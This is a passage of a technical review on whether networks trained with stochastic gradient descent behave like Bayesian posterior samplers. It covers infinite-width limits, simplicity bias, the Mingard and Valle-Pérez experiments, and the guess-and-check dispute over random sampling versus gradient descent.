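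The adaptive optimiser Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. In the example above, the two weights have identical gradients, so Adam moves them equally and their difference stays at 0.4. If the second feature is always twice the first, the model fits when w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. Starting from (0.3, −0.1), gradient descent moves the second weight twice as far as the first and ends at (0.48, 0.26). The data do not determine 2w₁ − w₂, and gradient descent leaves it at 0.7. Adam's rescaling cancels the factor of two, so Adam moves both weights equally and ends at (0.6, 0.2), which raises 2w₁ − w₂ to 1.0. Over random starts, the first weight averages one third with Adam and one fifth under the posterior.

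In *Stochastic natural gradient descent draws posterior samples in function space*, Smith, Duckworth and colleagues (2018) studied a noisy optimiser that rescales its steps by the local geometry of the model. In that setting, the rescaling can act like an extra factor in the prior, but only if it doesn't depend on the training labels. Adam's rescaling doesn't meet this condition, because Adam computes it from gradients of the loss, which depend on the labels.

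### Classification

Gradient descent does not exactly match the posterior for linear classifiers either. Suppose the two-feature model now classifies an input x as positive when x·w is above zero, and the training inputs are (1, 1), labelled positive, and (−1, −1), labelled negative. Any weights with a positive sum fit both inputs. With the all-or-nothing likelihood that Mingard and colleagues use, the posterior is the standard Gaussian restricted to the half-plane where the sum is positive. The first weight is positive in three quarters of that half-plane, so the posterior probability that the model classifies (1, 0) as positive is 3/4.

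Suppose we now train the same model in small steps with the exponential loss, which falls towards zero as the classifier becomes more confident but never reaches it. Half of the random starts already fit, and three quarters of these classify (1, 0) as positive. The other half start with weights whose sum is negative. If training stops as soon as the model fits, these runs end with the sum just above zero, and the sign of the difference between the weights determines how they classify (1, 0). Both signs are equally likely, so half of these runs classify it as positive, and the overall probability is 5/8. If training continues, the sum of the weights keeps growing while the difference stays fixed, so eventually every run classifies (1, 0) as positive.

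So P_SGD gives this classification a probability of anywhere from 5/8 to nearly 1, depending on when training stops, and P_B gives it 3/4. Wenger and colleagues prove a general result about long training for classification. If a linear classifier can separate the data, and the inputs meet a further condition, the seen part of the weights tends, after rescaling, to the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin. The unseen part keeps its prior distribution. Predictions therefore keep exactly their prior distribution on inputs that lie wholly in unseen directions, such as (1, −1). On inputs that mix seen and unseen directions, such as (1, 0), the seen part of the weights keeps growing and eventually outweighs the unseen part.

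### Why very wide networks behave like linear models

A neural network isn't linear in its parameters, but a sufficiently wide one behaves almost as if it were. With enough units in each layer, many tiny changes to individual parameters can add up to a large change in the output. Each parameter then stays close enough to its starting value for a straight-line approximation to hold:

f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ₀(x) + ∇f_θ₀(x)·(θ − θ₀)

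Here ∇f_θ₀(x) is the slope of the output with respect to each parameter at the start of training. The approximation is a linear model whose features are these slopes.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that, below a critical learning rate, the gap between a network's training path and that of its linear approximation shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. They also trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits. The relative change in the weights fell as one over the square root of the width in the first and last layers, and as one over the width in the layers between them.

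Sample-then-optimise works for linear models. Whether it also works for infinitely wide networks depends on two kernels, which are functions of a pair of inputs.

The first kernel describes networks before training. The output of a random network is a sum of contributions from the units in its last hidden layer. By the central limit theorem, this sum becomes Gaussian as the number of units grows. The outputs on any finite list of inputs also become jointly Gaussian, and a random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. The limit is the neural network Gaussian process, or NNGP. Its kernel is

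K(x, x′) = average of f_θ₀(x) f_θ₀(x′) over random initial parameters

This is the infinite-width form of the function prior. If K(x, x′) is large, a random network tends to give similar outputs on x and x′.

The other kernel describes the corrections made in training:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f_θ₀(x)·∇f_θ₀(x′)

It measures how much a gradient step on x′ changes the output on x. Jacot and colleagues named it the neural tangent kernel (NTK) in 2018. They proved that, with a suitable scaling of the parameters, as the width goes to infinity the kernel becomes the same for every random start and stays constant during training.

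### Training the last layer or every layer

Write K_xX for the values of K between a test input x and the training inputs X, and K_XX for its values among the training inputs, with the same notation for Θ. For noise-free labels y, the exact Bayesian posterior of an infinitely wide network has, at x,

mean = K_xX K_XX⁻¹ y

variance = K_xx − K_xX K_XX⁻¹ K_Xx

Training only the last layer, with every other layer fixed at its random initial values, makes the network a linear model with random features, and its tangent kernel is K. Lee and colleagues showed that in the infinite-width limit, gradient descent on the squared error then gives draws from this posterior.

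If one trains all the layers, the other parameters also contribute to the tangent kernel, so Θ is larger than K. At the end of training, the output on x is

f_∞(x) = f₀(x) + Θ_xX Θ_XX⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

This is the initial function plus a correction for its errors on the training data. A draw from any Gaussian process posterior can be written in the same form, and Lin, Antorán and colleagues (2023) use SGD to compute the correction in *Sampling from Gaussian Process Posteriors using Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Their SGD often stopped well short of the exact solution, but its predictions were still accurate near the data and returned to the prior far away. The errors were concentrated at the edges of well-sampled regions. Their correction uses the prior's own kernel, whereas in an ordinary wide network the initial function has covariance kernel K and the correction uses Θ.

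Lee and colleagues derived what this mismatch does. Over random starts, the trained output on x is Gaussian, with

mean = Θ_xX Θ_XX⁻¹ y

variance = K_xx + Θ_xX Θ_XX⁻¹ K_XX Θ_XX⁻¹ Θ_Xx − 2 Θ_xX Θ_XX⁻¹ K_Xx

This is not the posterior of any probabilistic model unless Θ is a constant multiple of K, as it is for networks with no biases and no non-linearity. The same problem arose with the two weights of unequal variance, where the prior's uncertainty and the training corrections were also distributed in different proportions.

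He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found a way to restore the match while still training every layer. The initial function varies too little, because its variance includes the last layer's share of Θ but not the share from earlier layers. He and colleagues supply the missing part by adding a random function δ to the network's output and leaving it fixed during training. To construct δ, they draw a second set of initial parameters θ*, set its last layer to zero, and compute

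δ(x) = ∇f_θ₀(x)·θ*

The initial function f₀ + δ then has kernel Θ, which matches the corrections. In the infinite-width limit, the trained output is an exact posterior draw, with

mean = Θ_xX Θ_XX⁻¹ y

variance = Θ_xx − Θ_xX Θ_XX⁻¹ Θ_Xx

The prior for this posterior has kernel Θ, so it differs from the distribution of functions that random networks compute. He and colleagues made gradient descent a Bayesian sampler by changing the prior to suit the training procedure.

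An invented example with one training input, labelled 1, and one test input illustrates the differences. K is 1 for each input with itself and 0.5 between the two. The earlier layers add 1 and 0.1 to these values, so Θ is 2 and 0.6.

| Procedure | Mean at the test input | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, or training only the last layer | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Training every layer | 0.30 | 0.79 |
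| Training every layer with He and colleagues' added function | 0.30 | 1.82 |

Part of the ranking in the last column holds in general. Training every layer never gives a smaller variance than the exact posterior with kernel K, because that posterior's correction leaves the least variance. The method of He et al. never gives a smaller variance than ordinary training, because it adds an independent source of variation.

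Training an ordinary wide network still partly washes out the influence of its initial function. On the training inputs, the correction cancels the initial function exactly, so every run gives the same outputs. On an input for which Θ is zero with every training input, the correction is zero and the network keeps its initial output. A Bayesian posterior behaves similarly, but it assigns different probabilities to the functions that fit the data.

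### Features that change during training

These limits leave out feature learning, in which hidden units change to represent whatever is useful for the task. A linear model can only reweight the features it starts with. An infinitely wide network in the NTK limit likewise uses features that its architecture and random initial parameters determine before it sees any data. Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026) point out in *Beyond NNGP* that the features are also fixed in the NNGP limit, so this restriction applies to exact Bayesian inference as well as gradient descent.

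A small change to the two-feature model produces behavior that the limits don't capture. Suppose we replace the weights w₁ and w₂ with u₁² and u₂², and train u₁ and u₂. The gradient for each u is then proportional to u itself, so training multiplies both by the same factor and keeps the ratio of the weights fixed instead of their difference. From initial weights of (0.03, 0.01), the linear model would end at (0.51, 0.49), with the difference still 0.02. The new model ends at (0.75, 0.25), so the difference grows to 0.5.

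Such amplification doesn't by itself rule out a Bayesian interpretation. If u₁ and u₂ start as standard Gaussians, training moves them straight towards or away from the origin until they reach the circle u₁² + u₂² = 1. All directions are equally likely at the start, so they are equally likely at the end. The posterior is also uniform around that circle, so the two distributions match exactly. This match depends on the symmetry between the features and fails if one feature is always twice the other.

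Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, studied this kind of amplification in networks with one hidden layer of 512 units. They trained the networks on sparse parity, where the label depends on whether a few particular inputs, out of many, contain an even or odd number of negative values. The training method was Langevin dynamics, a noisy form of gradient descent that samples a posterior in the long run. Below a critical number of training examples, the networks hardly learned the target. Above it, their alignment with the target rose abruptly and their error on new inputs fell fast, whereas the NNGP theory predicts only gradual improvement.

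Göring and colleagues attribute the fast improvement to units that happen to start slightly better aligned with the relevant inputs. These units receive larger gradients, which align them further. As they reduce the error, the other units receive weaker gradients and stay close to their initial state. With 1,000 training examples, a few units had aligned strongly with the target and most had not. A theory that gives each input its own adjustable prior variance reproduced the networks' learning curves, but the simpler theory without this adjustment did not.

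Because Langevin dynamics targets a posterior, the experiment shows that a finite network's Bayesian posterior can itself involve feature learning. Papagiannouli and colleagues prove something similar for very wide networks, provided the influence of the data grows with the width. The posterior then concentrates on functions h and kernels κ that together minimise

½ Σ (h(x_i) − y_i)² + ½ ‖h‖²_κ + I(κ)

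The first term measures the misfit to the data, the second measures how unusual h is for a Gaussian process with kernel κ, and I(κ) measures how unlikely a random network is to have that kernel. Unless all the labels are zero, the best κ differs from the NNGP kernel, so the features depend on the data. This theorem is about the posterior and doesn't establish that gradient descent would reach the same kernel.

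Engineers can also make features change during ordinary training, at any width, by choosing suitable initial variances and learning rates for each layer. Wenger and colleagues use one such scheme, the maximal update parametrisation, and also interpret its initial distribution as a prior. Their theorems justify this interpretation for linear models, but for networks that learn features their evidence is experimental.

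## How closely trained networks match the posterior over functions

The exact results for linear models and infinitely wide networks don't cover the networks that engineers train, so researchers have tried to measure how closely those networks match the posterior. The most detailed measurements come from a group at the University of Oxford that was trying to explain why networks generalise. The group argues that a network's architecture gives simple functions far more prior probability than complicated ones, and that SGD finds functions roughly in proportion to that probability.

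### The prior towards simple functions

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis estimated a network's function prior by drawing its parameters at random up to ten billion times. The network has seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2¹²⁸ such strings (about 3.4 × 10³⁸).

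If all functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never give the same one twice. In fact some functions came up again and again. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to

P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2¹²⁸)

which gives the most common function about 1.1% of all draws. The common functions were also simple. Valle-Pérez and his co-authors measured this with Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low when a compression algorithm can rebuild the string from a few repeated pieces.

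They had a theoretical reason to expect this. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints f. One way to describe f is to describe the parameter-function map, use it to work out the probability of every function, and then pick out f with a code that gives probable functions short codewords. Such a code needs about −log₂ P(f) bits for f. The shortest description of f can't be longer than this one, so

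K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + K(map) + constant

Rearranging gives an upper bound on the prior:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + K(map) + constant)

Ignoring the constant, a function that takes 100 bits to describe once the map is known has a prior probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. No program can compute K(f) in general, so Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis used a practical version of the bound,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

where K̃(f) is a computable estimate such as Lempel–Ziv complexity, and a and b depend on the map but not on f.

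For real networks, this bound is only suggestive. It limits how probable a complicated function can be, but it allows simple functions to be rare as well. It would still hold if every function had the same tiny probability, and so no bias. The derivation requires the map to be simple compared with the functions it produces. The practical version also requires the map to be non-linear, to have many more parameter settings than functions, and not to produce mostly random-looking outputs, which a compression algorithm would wrongly score as complex. Valle-Pérez and his co-authors call this last condition the least understood. The bound also applies to RNA folding and to a formula for pricing financial options, so it can't explain what is special about neural networks.

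The evidence that networks favour simple functions therefore comes mainly from random sampling. In a larger test, Valle-Pérez and his co-authors drew 250 random settings of a four-layer image network and used each to label 1,000 photographs. They measured each labelling's complexity by the share of photographs that a small change could move into the other class. More complex labellings were again less probable.

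A theorem of David McAllester's links such a prior to generalisation. Suppose we draw functions from the exact posterior P_B(f|S), given m training examples, and their average error on new inputs is ε. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

P(S) is the probability that a random network fits the whole training set. The higher P(S) is, the lower the error limit guaranteed by the theorem. For an image network and 10,000 handwritten digits, the limit was 13.4%, and networks trained with SGD had an error of 2.3%. For colour photographs, the figures were 48.5% and 32.0%. The 13.4% limit corresponds to a P(S) of about 10⁻⁶²⁰, which is far too small for guess and check to be practical but much larger than the 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ chance of getting 10,000 labels right by tossing a coin.

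The theorem is about draws from the posterior, so to apply it to trained networks, Valle-Pérez and his co-authors assumed that SGD samples nearly uniformly from the parameters that fit the training set. They tested this on the small binary network, using 118 of the 128 inputs for training. Plain SGD never reached a perfect fit, so they used Adam and a variant of SGD that picks difficult examples more often. The probabilities of individual functions came close to an approximate posterior when the prior's weights had a standard deviation of 10, but the correlation was much worse with a standard deviation of 1. A match that depends on choosing the prior's variance is weaker evidence than one that uses the network's initialization distribution as the prior.

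### A million networks trained on the same digits

Mingard and colleagues made that comparison on a larger scale, with a prior almost identical to the starting distribution. In their main experiment, they trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. They counted trained networks as the same function if the networks gave the same labels to 100 test images, so there were 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions.

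They trained the network with SGD a million times from random starts, using squared error as the loss. Each run stopped after the first pass through the data at which the network classified every training image correctly. They estimated P_SGD(f|S) by counting how often each labelling of the test images occurred. To estimate P_B(f|S), they drew a million samples from the posterior of the corresponding neural network Gaussian process and used the sign of each output as the label.

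The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in each distribution. The two methods' probabilities for a shared function typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

Some of this agreement follows from both methods being accurate. Only about 167,000 of the 10³⁰ labellings have three errors or fewer, so two methods that average fewer than two errors will mostly produce labellings from this small set. Accuracy alone doesn't explain why both favour the same few tens of functions within it. Mingard and colleagues found that a few images were much harder than the rest, and that errors on different images were nearly independent. Multiplying the error rates for single images therefore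 predicted the probability of a whole labelling quite well. So the two methods agree over the 913 functions largely because they misclassify the same few images at similar rates.

The agreement is still closer than one would expect from the theory of wide networks. Mingard and colleagues also sampled the neural tangent kernel limit, in which training every layer doesn't give draws from the Gaussian process posterior. The functions they found in ten million samples covered 77.5% of the posterior's probability but only 65.8% of SGD's. The real networks were thus closer to the Bayesian posterior than to the limit meant to describe their training. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the limit's infinitely small learning rate may be responsible, but don't settle the question.

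Changing the architecture shifted both distributions in the same direction. On images of clothing, adding max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image, made the most accurate function more probable under both Adam and the posterior. With squared error, the same labelling occurred more than 99% of the time under both SGD and the posterior.

### Where the match weakens

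The overlap was smaller on other tasks. The table covers four experiments in which Mingard and colleagues trained with squared error and sampled the posterior directly. "Shared functions" are functions that appeared in both samples.

| Task and optimiser | Test error, trained networks | Test error, posterior | Shared functions' part of the trained networks' probability | Shared functions' part of the posterior |
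|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, SGD | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.70% | 99.96% |
| Film reviews, Adadelta | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Radar signals, Adam | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |
| Digits with 20% of training labels randomised, SGD | 13.4% | 5.80% | 24.3% | 99.3% |

The figures for film reviews probably understate the match, because they come from only 2,200 trained networks and 26,000 posterior samples. With so few, a moderately rare function can easily appear in one set and not the other. In the radar task, which had just 301 training examples, nearly everything Adam found was also in the posterior sample, but more than half of the posterior's probability lay on functions Adam never found.

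Randomised labels caused a more serious mismatch. SGD found nearly all the functions to which the posterior gave high probability, but about three quarters of its runs ended at functions that never appeared in the posterior sample. (The plots and the appendix name SGD as the optimiser, but one caption names Adam, probably by mistake.) The trained networks also had more than twice the test error. More samples would reveal more shared functions, but they wouldn't remove that difference. Many real datasets contain mislabelled examples, so this mismatch matters in practice.

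The match was also poor with little data. When networks were trained with the optimiser Adagrad on 1,000 digits, functions from the posterior sample accounted for only about 40% of the trained networks' probability, compared with nearly all of it at 5,000 or 10,000 digits. In runs with Adam, going from 1,000 to 20,000 training images tightened the correlation and cut the test error from 6.65% to 0.89%. The tighter correlation doesn't show that Adam becomes more Bayesian as data grow, because at an error of 0.89% most networks get at most one or two of the 100 test images wrong, which leaves few labellings on which the two distributions could disagree.

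Optimiser settings also affect the result, although the posterior does not depend on them. Mingard and colleagues trained the digit network with Adam and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The test error was 1.13% with batches of 32 images, 2.20% with 128 and 2.67% with 512. Quadrupling the learning rate for the largest batches reduced the error to 2.14%, and the most common functions then had nearly the same probabilities as with batches of 128. With squared error, larger batches gave better results.

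With batches of 128 and cross-entropy, the test error was 1.02% for RMSprop, 1.23% for Adadelta, 2.20% for Adam and 2.63% for Adagrad. The posterior was the same for all four, but the choice of optimiser changed the error by a factor of about 2.6. Training for another 64 passes after the first perfect fit lowered Adam's error to 1.73% and brought its probabilities closer to the posterior.

Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order. That is reasonable when explaining why networks generalise at all, because the prior probabilities of functions that fit the training set differ by many orders of magnitude. But a factor of two or three may change the prediction of which of two plausible functions a network will learn.

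### Large regions and frequent outcomes

Mingard and colleagues explain the match by comparing two volumes of parameter space, both weighted by the distribution of the initial parameters. V_B(f) is the volume of parameters for which the network computes the function f. V_SGD(f) is the volume of f's basin of attraction, the initial parameters from which training leads to f.

If V_B is 10²⁰ times larger for one function than for another, the first function probably also has the larger basin. Random starting points are far more likely to lie near the first function's region, and something else about training would have to favour the second function enormously to offset this. By the same argument, the match should weaken when the regions are closer in size. Mingard and colleagues found that randomising labels makes the posterior less lopsided, which is consistent with the poor match in that experiment.

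This argument is about what is likely and doesn't prove that the volumes are proportional. Training can reach a small region from many starting points, or a large one from only a few. Even in the linear classifier with two features, one classification had three quarters of the posterior, but only five eighths of the runs that stopped at the first perfect fit ended there. The argument doesn't limit how large such a discrepancy could become in a deep network.

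Their second explanation comes from evolutionary biology. RNA molecules fold into shapes, and some shapes result from vastly more sequences than others. Schaper and Louis argued in 2014 that a population searching by random mutation tends to find the shapes with many sequences first, an effect they called the arrival of the frequent. The chance of reaching a shape is roughly proportional to how often random sequences produce it. Mingard and colleagues prefer this comparison to one with a physical system reaching equilibrium, because they stop training as soon as the network fits the training data perfectly, which may be too early for it to have reached equilibrium.

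The comparison is still only an analogy. Mutations are random with respect to their effects, while every step of SGD uses the slope of the loss, so a result about search by mutation doesn't automatically hold for SGD. Mingard and colleagues say the parallel needs more work.

### Changing the prior

The prior and the results of training could also be correlated because some other property of networks affects both. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) tests the prior's role more directly by changing the prior and observing the effect on the trained networks.

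They used networks with ten layers of 40 units, again with seven binary inputs. The units apply the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The network's behaviour depends on σ_w, which sets the spread of its random weights. When σ_w is small, the network is in the ordered regime, and similar inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers. When σ_w is large, the network is in the chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and the prior's bias towards simple functions weakens.

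The required strength of the bias toward simple functions depends on how many functions there are at each level of complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found something close to this at σ_w = 1.

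Suppose instead that the probability is proportional to 2^(−0.9K). Going from K = 20 to K = 120 then makes each function 2⁹⁰ times less probable, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ times as many of them, so their total probability rises by a factor of about 1,000. Similarly, at σ_w = 8 the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function, but the complicated ones were so numerous that they dominated the prior.

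Mingard, Rees and colleagues trained networks with σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 on 64 of the 128 inputs, using the variant of SGD that favours difficult examples. When the target function was simple, the networks with σ_w = 1 did much better on the remaining inputs. They usually learned functions simpler than the target, while those with σ_w = 8 usually learned more complicated ones. Both did badly when the target was very complex.

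They also predicted the complexity of the learned functions without using the results of training. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits m random examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. With 64 examples, for instance, a function that is wrong on 5% of inputs has about a 4% chance of fitting them all. Averaged over training sets, the predicted posterior is

P(K|S) ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)^m

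where P(K) is the total prior probability of functions with complexity K, and the average covers the five most accurate functions at that complexity. This simple formula reproduced the main features of the results from 1,000 training runs, for both priors and for several targets and training-set sizes.

This is better evidence than a correlation under a single prior, but the formula predicts only how complex the learned function will be, not which function it is. Changing σ_w also affects more than the prior, because it sets the scale of the initial weights, which alters the gradients that SGD follows. Part of the difference between the two kinds of network could therefore come from training rather than the prior.

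Mingard, Rees and colleagues couldn't calculate a posterior for real images, so they could only check the direction of the effect. Test error on digits and colour photographs rose with σ_w and with depth, as expected. They accept that SGD may add useful biases of its own, especially through feature learning. Mingard limits the claim further in his doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), where he writes that optimisers approximate Bayesian inference for wide networks and treats feature learning as where the approximation fails.

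### Objections and replies

Nearly all these experiments use two-class problems and compare functions on 100 or fewer test inputs. The test sets are small because a function must appear several times among the samples before its probability can be estimated, and Mingard and colleagues calculate that doubling the test set roughly squares the number of samples required. A second set of 100 digits gave similar results. Because errors on different images are nearly independent, Mingard and colleagues suggest estimating probabilities on larger sets by multiplying the results from smaller ones.

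Discrepancies between SGD and the posterior also multiply. If SGD gives a function twice the posterior's probability on each of 100 separate sets of 100 images, it gives the function 2¹⁰⁰ times the posterior's probability on all 10,000. The error rates for single images could still agree well, so predictions about individual images would remain useful. But the finding that P_SGD is within a factor of ten of P_B applies to small test sets and doesn't extend to a network's behaviour as a whole.

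Another objection is that nobody computed the posterior of the actual networks. The Gaussian process describes infinitely wide networks, whose features stay fixed. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis labelled ten digits with ten million random networks of finite width and found nearly the same probabilities as from the Gaussian process. This supports using the Gaussian process to approximate the prior on a few inputs, but conditioning on 10,000 labels is a harder test.

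With cross-entropy, the estimates rely on a further approximation, expectation propagation, which tends to underestimate probabilities. Mingard and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying all the estimates for a task by a constant. It was 3.59 for digits but about 115,000 for film reviews, so only the relative probabilities mean much for the film reviews. They also used guess and check on the small binary network, with ten billion draws and 32 training inputs. The resulting probabilities correlated with those from SGD and were similar in size, although SGD with cross-entropy gave the most likely function about twice its posterior probability. For the more complex targets, the expectation propagation estimates were far too low, which suggests that some of the mismatch in the larger experiments comes from the approximation rather than from SGD.

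Another criticism is that Lempel–Ziv complexity treats a function as a string of labels and ignores which inputs are close together. With images or other continuous inputs, the bias might be towards smooth functions, which change little between similar inputs. Smooth functions have short descriptions, but so do many functions that aren't smooth. A bias towards smoothness would help a network interpolate between training examples without giving it a general bias towards short programs.

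Defenders of the simplicity claim reply that the result doesn't depend on one measure of complexity. Valle-Pérez and his co-authors found similar patterns using the size of the shortest logical formula for a function and measures of how easily small changes to an input alter the output. Critics answer that these measures agree on strings of labels, and that turning a problem about images into a string may discard the structure that matters.

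The rule a network learns may not be the one with the shortest program. Suppose we train a fully connected network to copy binary numbers, using only odd numbers, so that the last digit is always 1. Copying the last digit and always writing 1 both fit the data. Copying it gives the shorter program, because the same rule then covers every digit. But the network has separate weights for each output digit, so learning to copy the other digits does little to make it copy the last one. It may well write 1 as the last digit of even numbers too.

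This criticism affects the claim about what the prior favours, but not the comparison between P_SGD and P_B, which uses no measure of complexity.

### If the match were exact

If P_SGD equalled P_B, the odds between two functions that both fit S would stay at their prior value:

P_SGD(f₁|S) / P_SGD(f₂|S) = P(f₁) / P(f₂)

More data could eliminate one of the functions by contradicting it, but among functions that fit, the prior would never wash out.

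An approximate match to the posterior is enough to infer which of two functions SGD is more likely to find only when the prior odds are lopsided. If random networks compute one function a million times as often as another, and SGD's odds are within a factor of ten of the posterior's, SGD is still far more likely to find the first. If the prior odds are three to one, an error of that size could make the second more likely.

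The experiments also don't measure the odds between the digit reader and the perfect photograph reader. Mingard and colleagues took their test images from the same collection as their training images. If stacked test images were chosen this way, the two readers would agree on every image and so count as a single function. To compare their probabilities under SGD and the posterior, the test set would have to include images that the two label differently, such as a zero stacked with a truck.

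## Random sampling compared with gradient descent at equal training fit

Mingard and colleagues mostly compared SGD with a Gaussian process, because the exact posterior of a finite network is hard to sample. Guess and check avoids this approximation, because the random networks it keeps are exact draws from P_B(f|S). If SGD gives different results with the same architecture and training set, error in approximating the posterior can't explain the difference.

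The drawback of random sampling is that it can take a huge number of draws. If P(S) is the share of random networks that fit the training set, finding one takes 1/P(S) draws on average. If a random network's answers were coin tosses, a two-class problem would need 65,536 draws for 16 examples and about 4.3 billion for 32, doubling with each example. With ten classes, each example would multiply the number by ten. Networks usually need fewer draws than this because their prior favours simple functions, but the number still rises steeply as the training set grows.

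It does have a ceiling. Suppose a random network computes the true labelling function with probability p̃. Guess and check then needs at most 1/p̃ draws on average, however large the training set. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, used this to prove that a network found by guess and check has an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of training examples exceeds

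[−ln p̃ + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε

Guess and check in effect selects from about 1/p̃ candidates drawn independently of the training data. A candidate with high error on new data is unlikely to fit a large training set, so the number of examples needed to rule out such candidates grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates.

As an example, a network has 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and no biases, and each of its 1,100 weights takes one of 16 values, including zero. If two hidden units are enough to compute the true function, a random network computes it whenever two of its units have the right weights and the other 98 have outgoing weights of zero. This fixes 120 weights, so the probability p̃ that a random network computes the function is at least 16⁻¹²⁰. By the theorem, about 6,800 examples are then enough for an error below 5% with 90% probability, but finding such a network by random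 sampling could take 10¹⁴⁴ draws.

Results like this support the volume hypothesis, the claim that networks generalise because parameters that generalise well make up most of the volume of parameters that fit the training data. They don't show whether SGD selects among these fits as random sampling does, since random fits could generalise well even if SGD tended to find quite different ones.

### The dispute over sixteen digits

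In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed the volume hypothesis after training networks without gradients. They repeatedly drew the weights of LeNet, a small image network, uniformly between −1 and 1 until the network classified every training image correctly. The training sets contained between 2 and 32 images from two classes. The network had more than 10,000 parameters and was flexible enough to fit the training images while getting all 10,000 test images wrong. Yet the randomly drawn networks that fit the training images did about as well on the test images as networks trained with SGD.

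This result depended on comparing only networks with similar training losses. The slides for a talk, *Loss landscape is all you need*, explain that the networks were sorted by training loss after their weights were normalised. Without the sorting, SGD did much better, because most of the random networks had higher losses. But P_B includes every fit in proportion to its volume. If SGD mostly finds low-loss networks and random sampling seldom does, SGD's distribution differs from P_B even if the two agree at each level of loss.

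Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found another problem: weights between −1 and 1 are large for this network and produce large outputs. By the time the network trained by SGD classifies every training image correctly, it is so confident that its loss is close to zero. The gradients are then tiny, so training practically stops, even if some images lie very close to the boundary between the classes.

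Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 2,000 networks and 16 MNIST images of zeros and sevens. With the old initialisation, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that scales each layer's starting weights according to its number of inputs, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while guess and check did about as well as before.

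The size of the weights doesn't affect guess and check because the network uses ReLU units. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by a positive number multiplies the outputs by the same number and leaves every classification unchanged, so the posterior over functions is the same for both sizes of weights. SGD's results differ greatly between the two sizes, so P_SGD can't equal P_B in both cases. The two clearly differ with Kaiming initialisation, where guess and check makes more than four times as many errors as SGD.

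After a single pass through the data, Peleg and Hein's SGD networks had normalised losses similar to those of the random networks, and they were more accurate at the same loss. This answers a possible objection that SGD had more training than it needed, since Peleg and Hein's full runs took 60 passes, whereas Mingard and colleagues usually stopped at the first perfect fit. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check that already fitted all 16 training images, and the further training improved almost all of them on the test images.

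Some of SGD's lead may come from its loss function rather than from how it searches. The all-or-nothing likelihood is the same for a network that barely fits as for a confident one, whereas cross-entropy, which Peleg and Hein used for SGD, is lower for the confident one. A network that barely fits gives each label a probability just over one half, so it gives all 16 labels together a probability of about 1 in 65,000, while a confident network gives them a probability close to one. A posterior based on cross-entropy could therefore favour confident networks too, although not by much if the prior's weights are so large that most random fits are already confident. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the loss function from that of the search.

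### Wider and deeper networks

Peleg and Hein also varied the width of three kinds of network. Wider networks were more accurate when trained with SGD, but guess and check was about equally accurate at every width. The share of random networks that fitted the training data didn't change with width either. Peleg and Hein concluded that width helps because SGD finds solutions in wider networks that leave more room between the images and the class boundary.

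Adding layers, by contrast, made guess and check less accurate, made SGD less accurate or left its accuracy unchanged, and reduced the share of random networks that fitted the data. Because the two methods responded similarly, Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful with larger training sets.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) proves results about width and depth for matrix factorisation, where the model is a product of several matrices and must recover an unknown matrix from incomplete measurements. Suppose the unknown matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, ?), and one row is a multiple of the other, so the missing entry is 6. Fitting the three known entries is easy, so the test is whether the model also predicts the 6.

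As the layers get wider, guess and check gets worse at this task, and gradient descent provably does better. The entries of a random product become nearly independent, so the three known entries give almost no information about the fourth, and guess and check in effect draws it from the prior. Guess and check improves with depth, because one direction comes to dominate in a product of many random matrices. The rows are then nearly multiples of each other, which favours 6 for the missing entry.

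Depth helped random sampling in matrix factorisation but hurt it in Peleg and Hein's experiments. The benefit depends on the true matrix having the structure that deep products favour, so an architecture's effect on the posterior can help or hurt depending on the task.

### Counting the networks that fit

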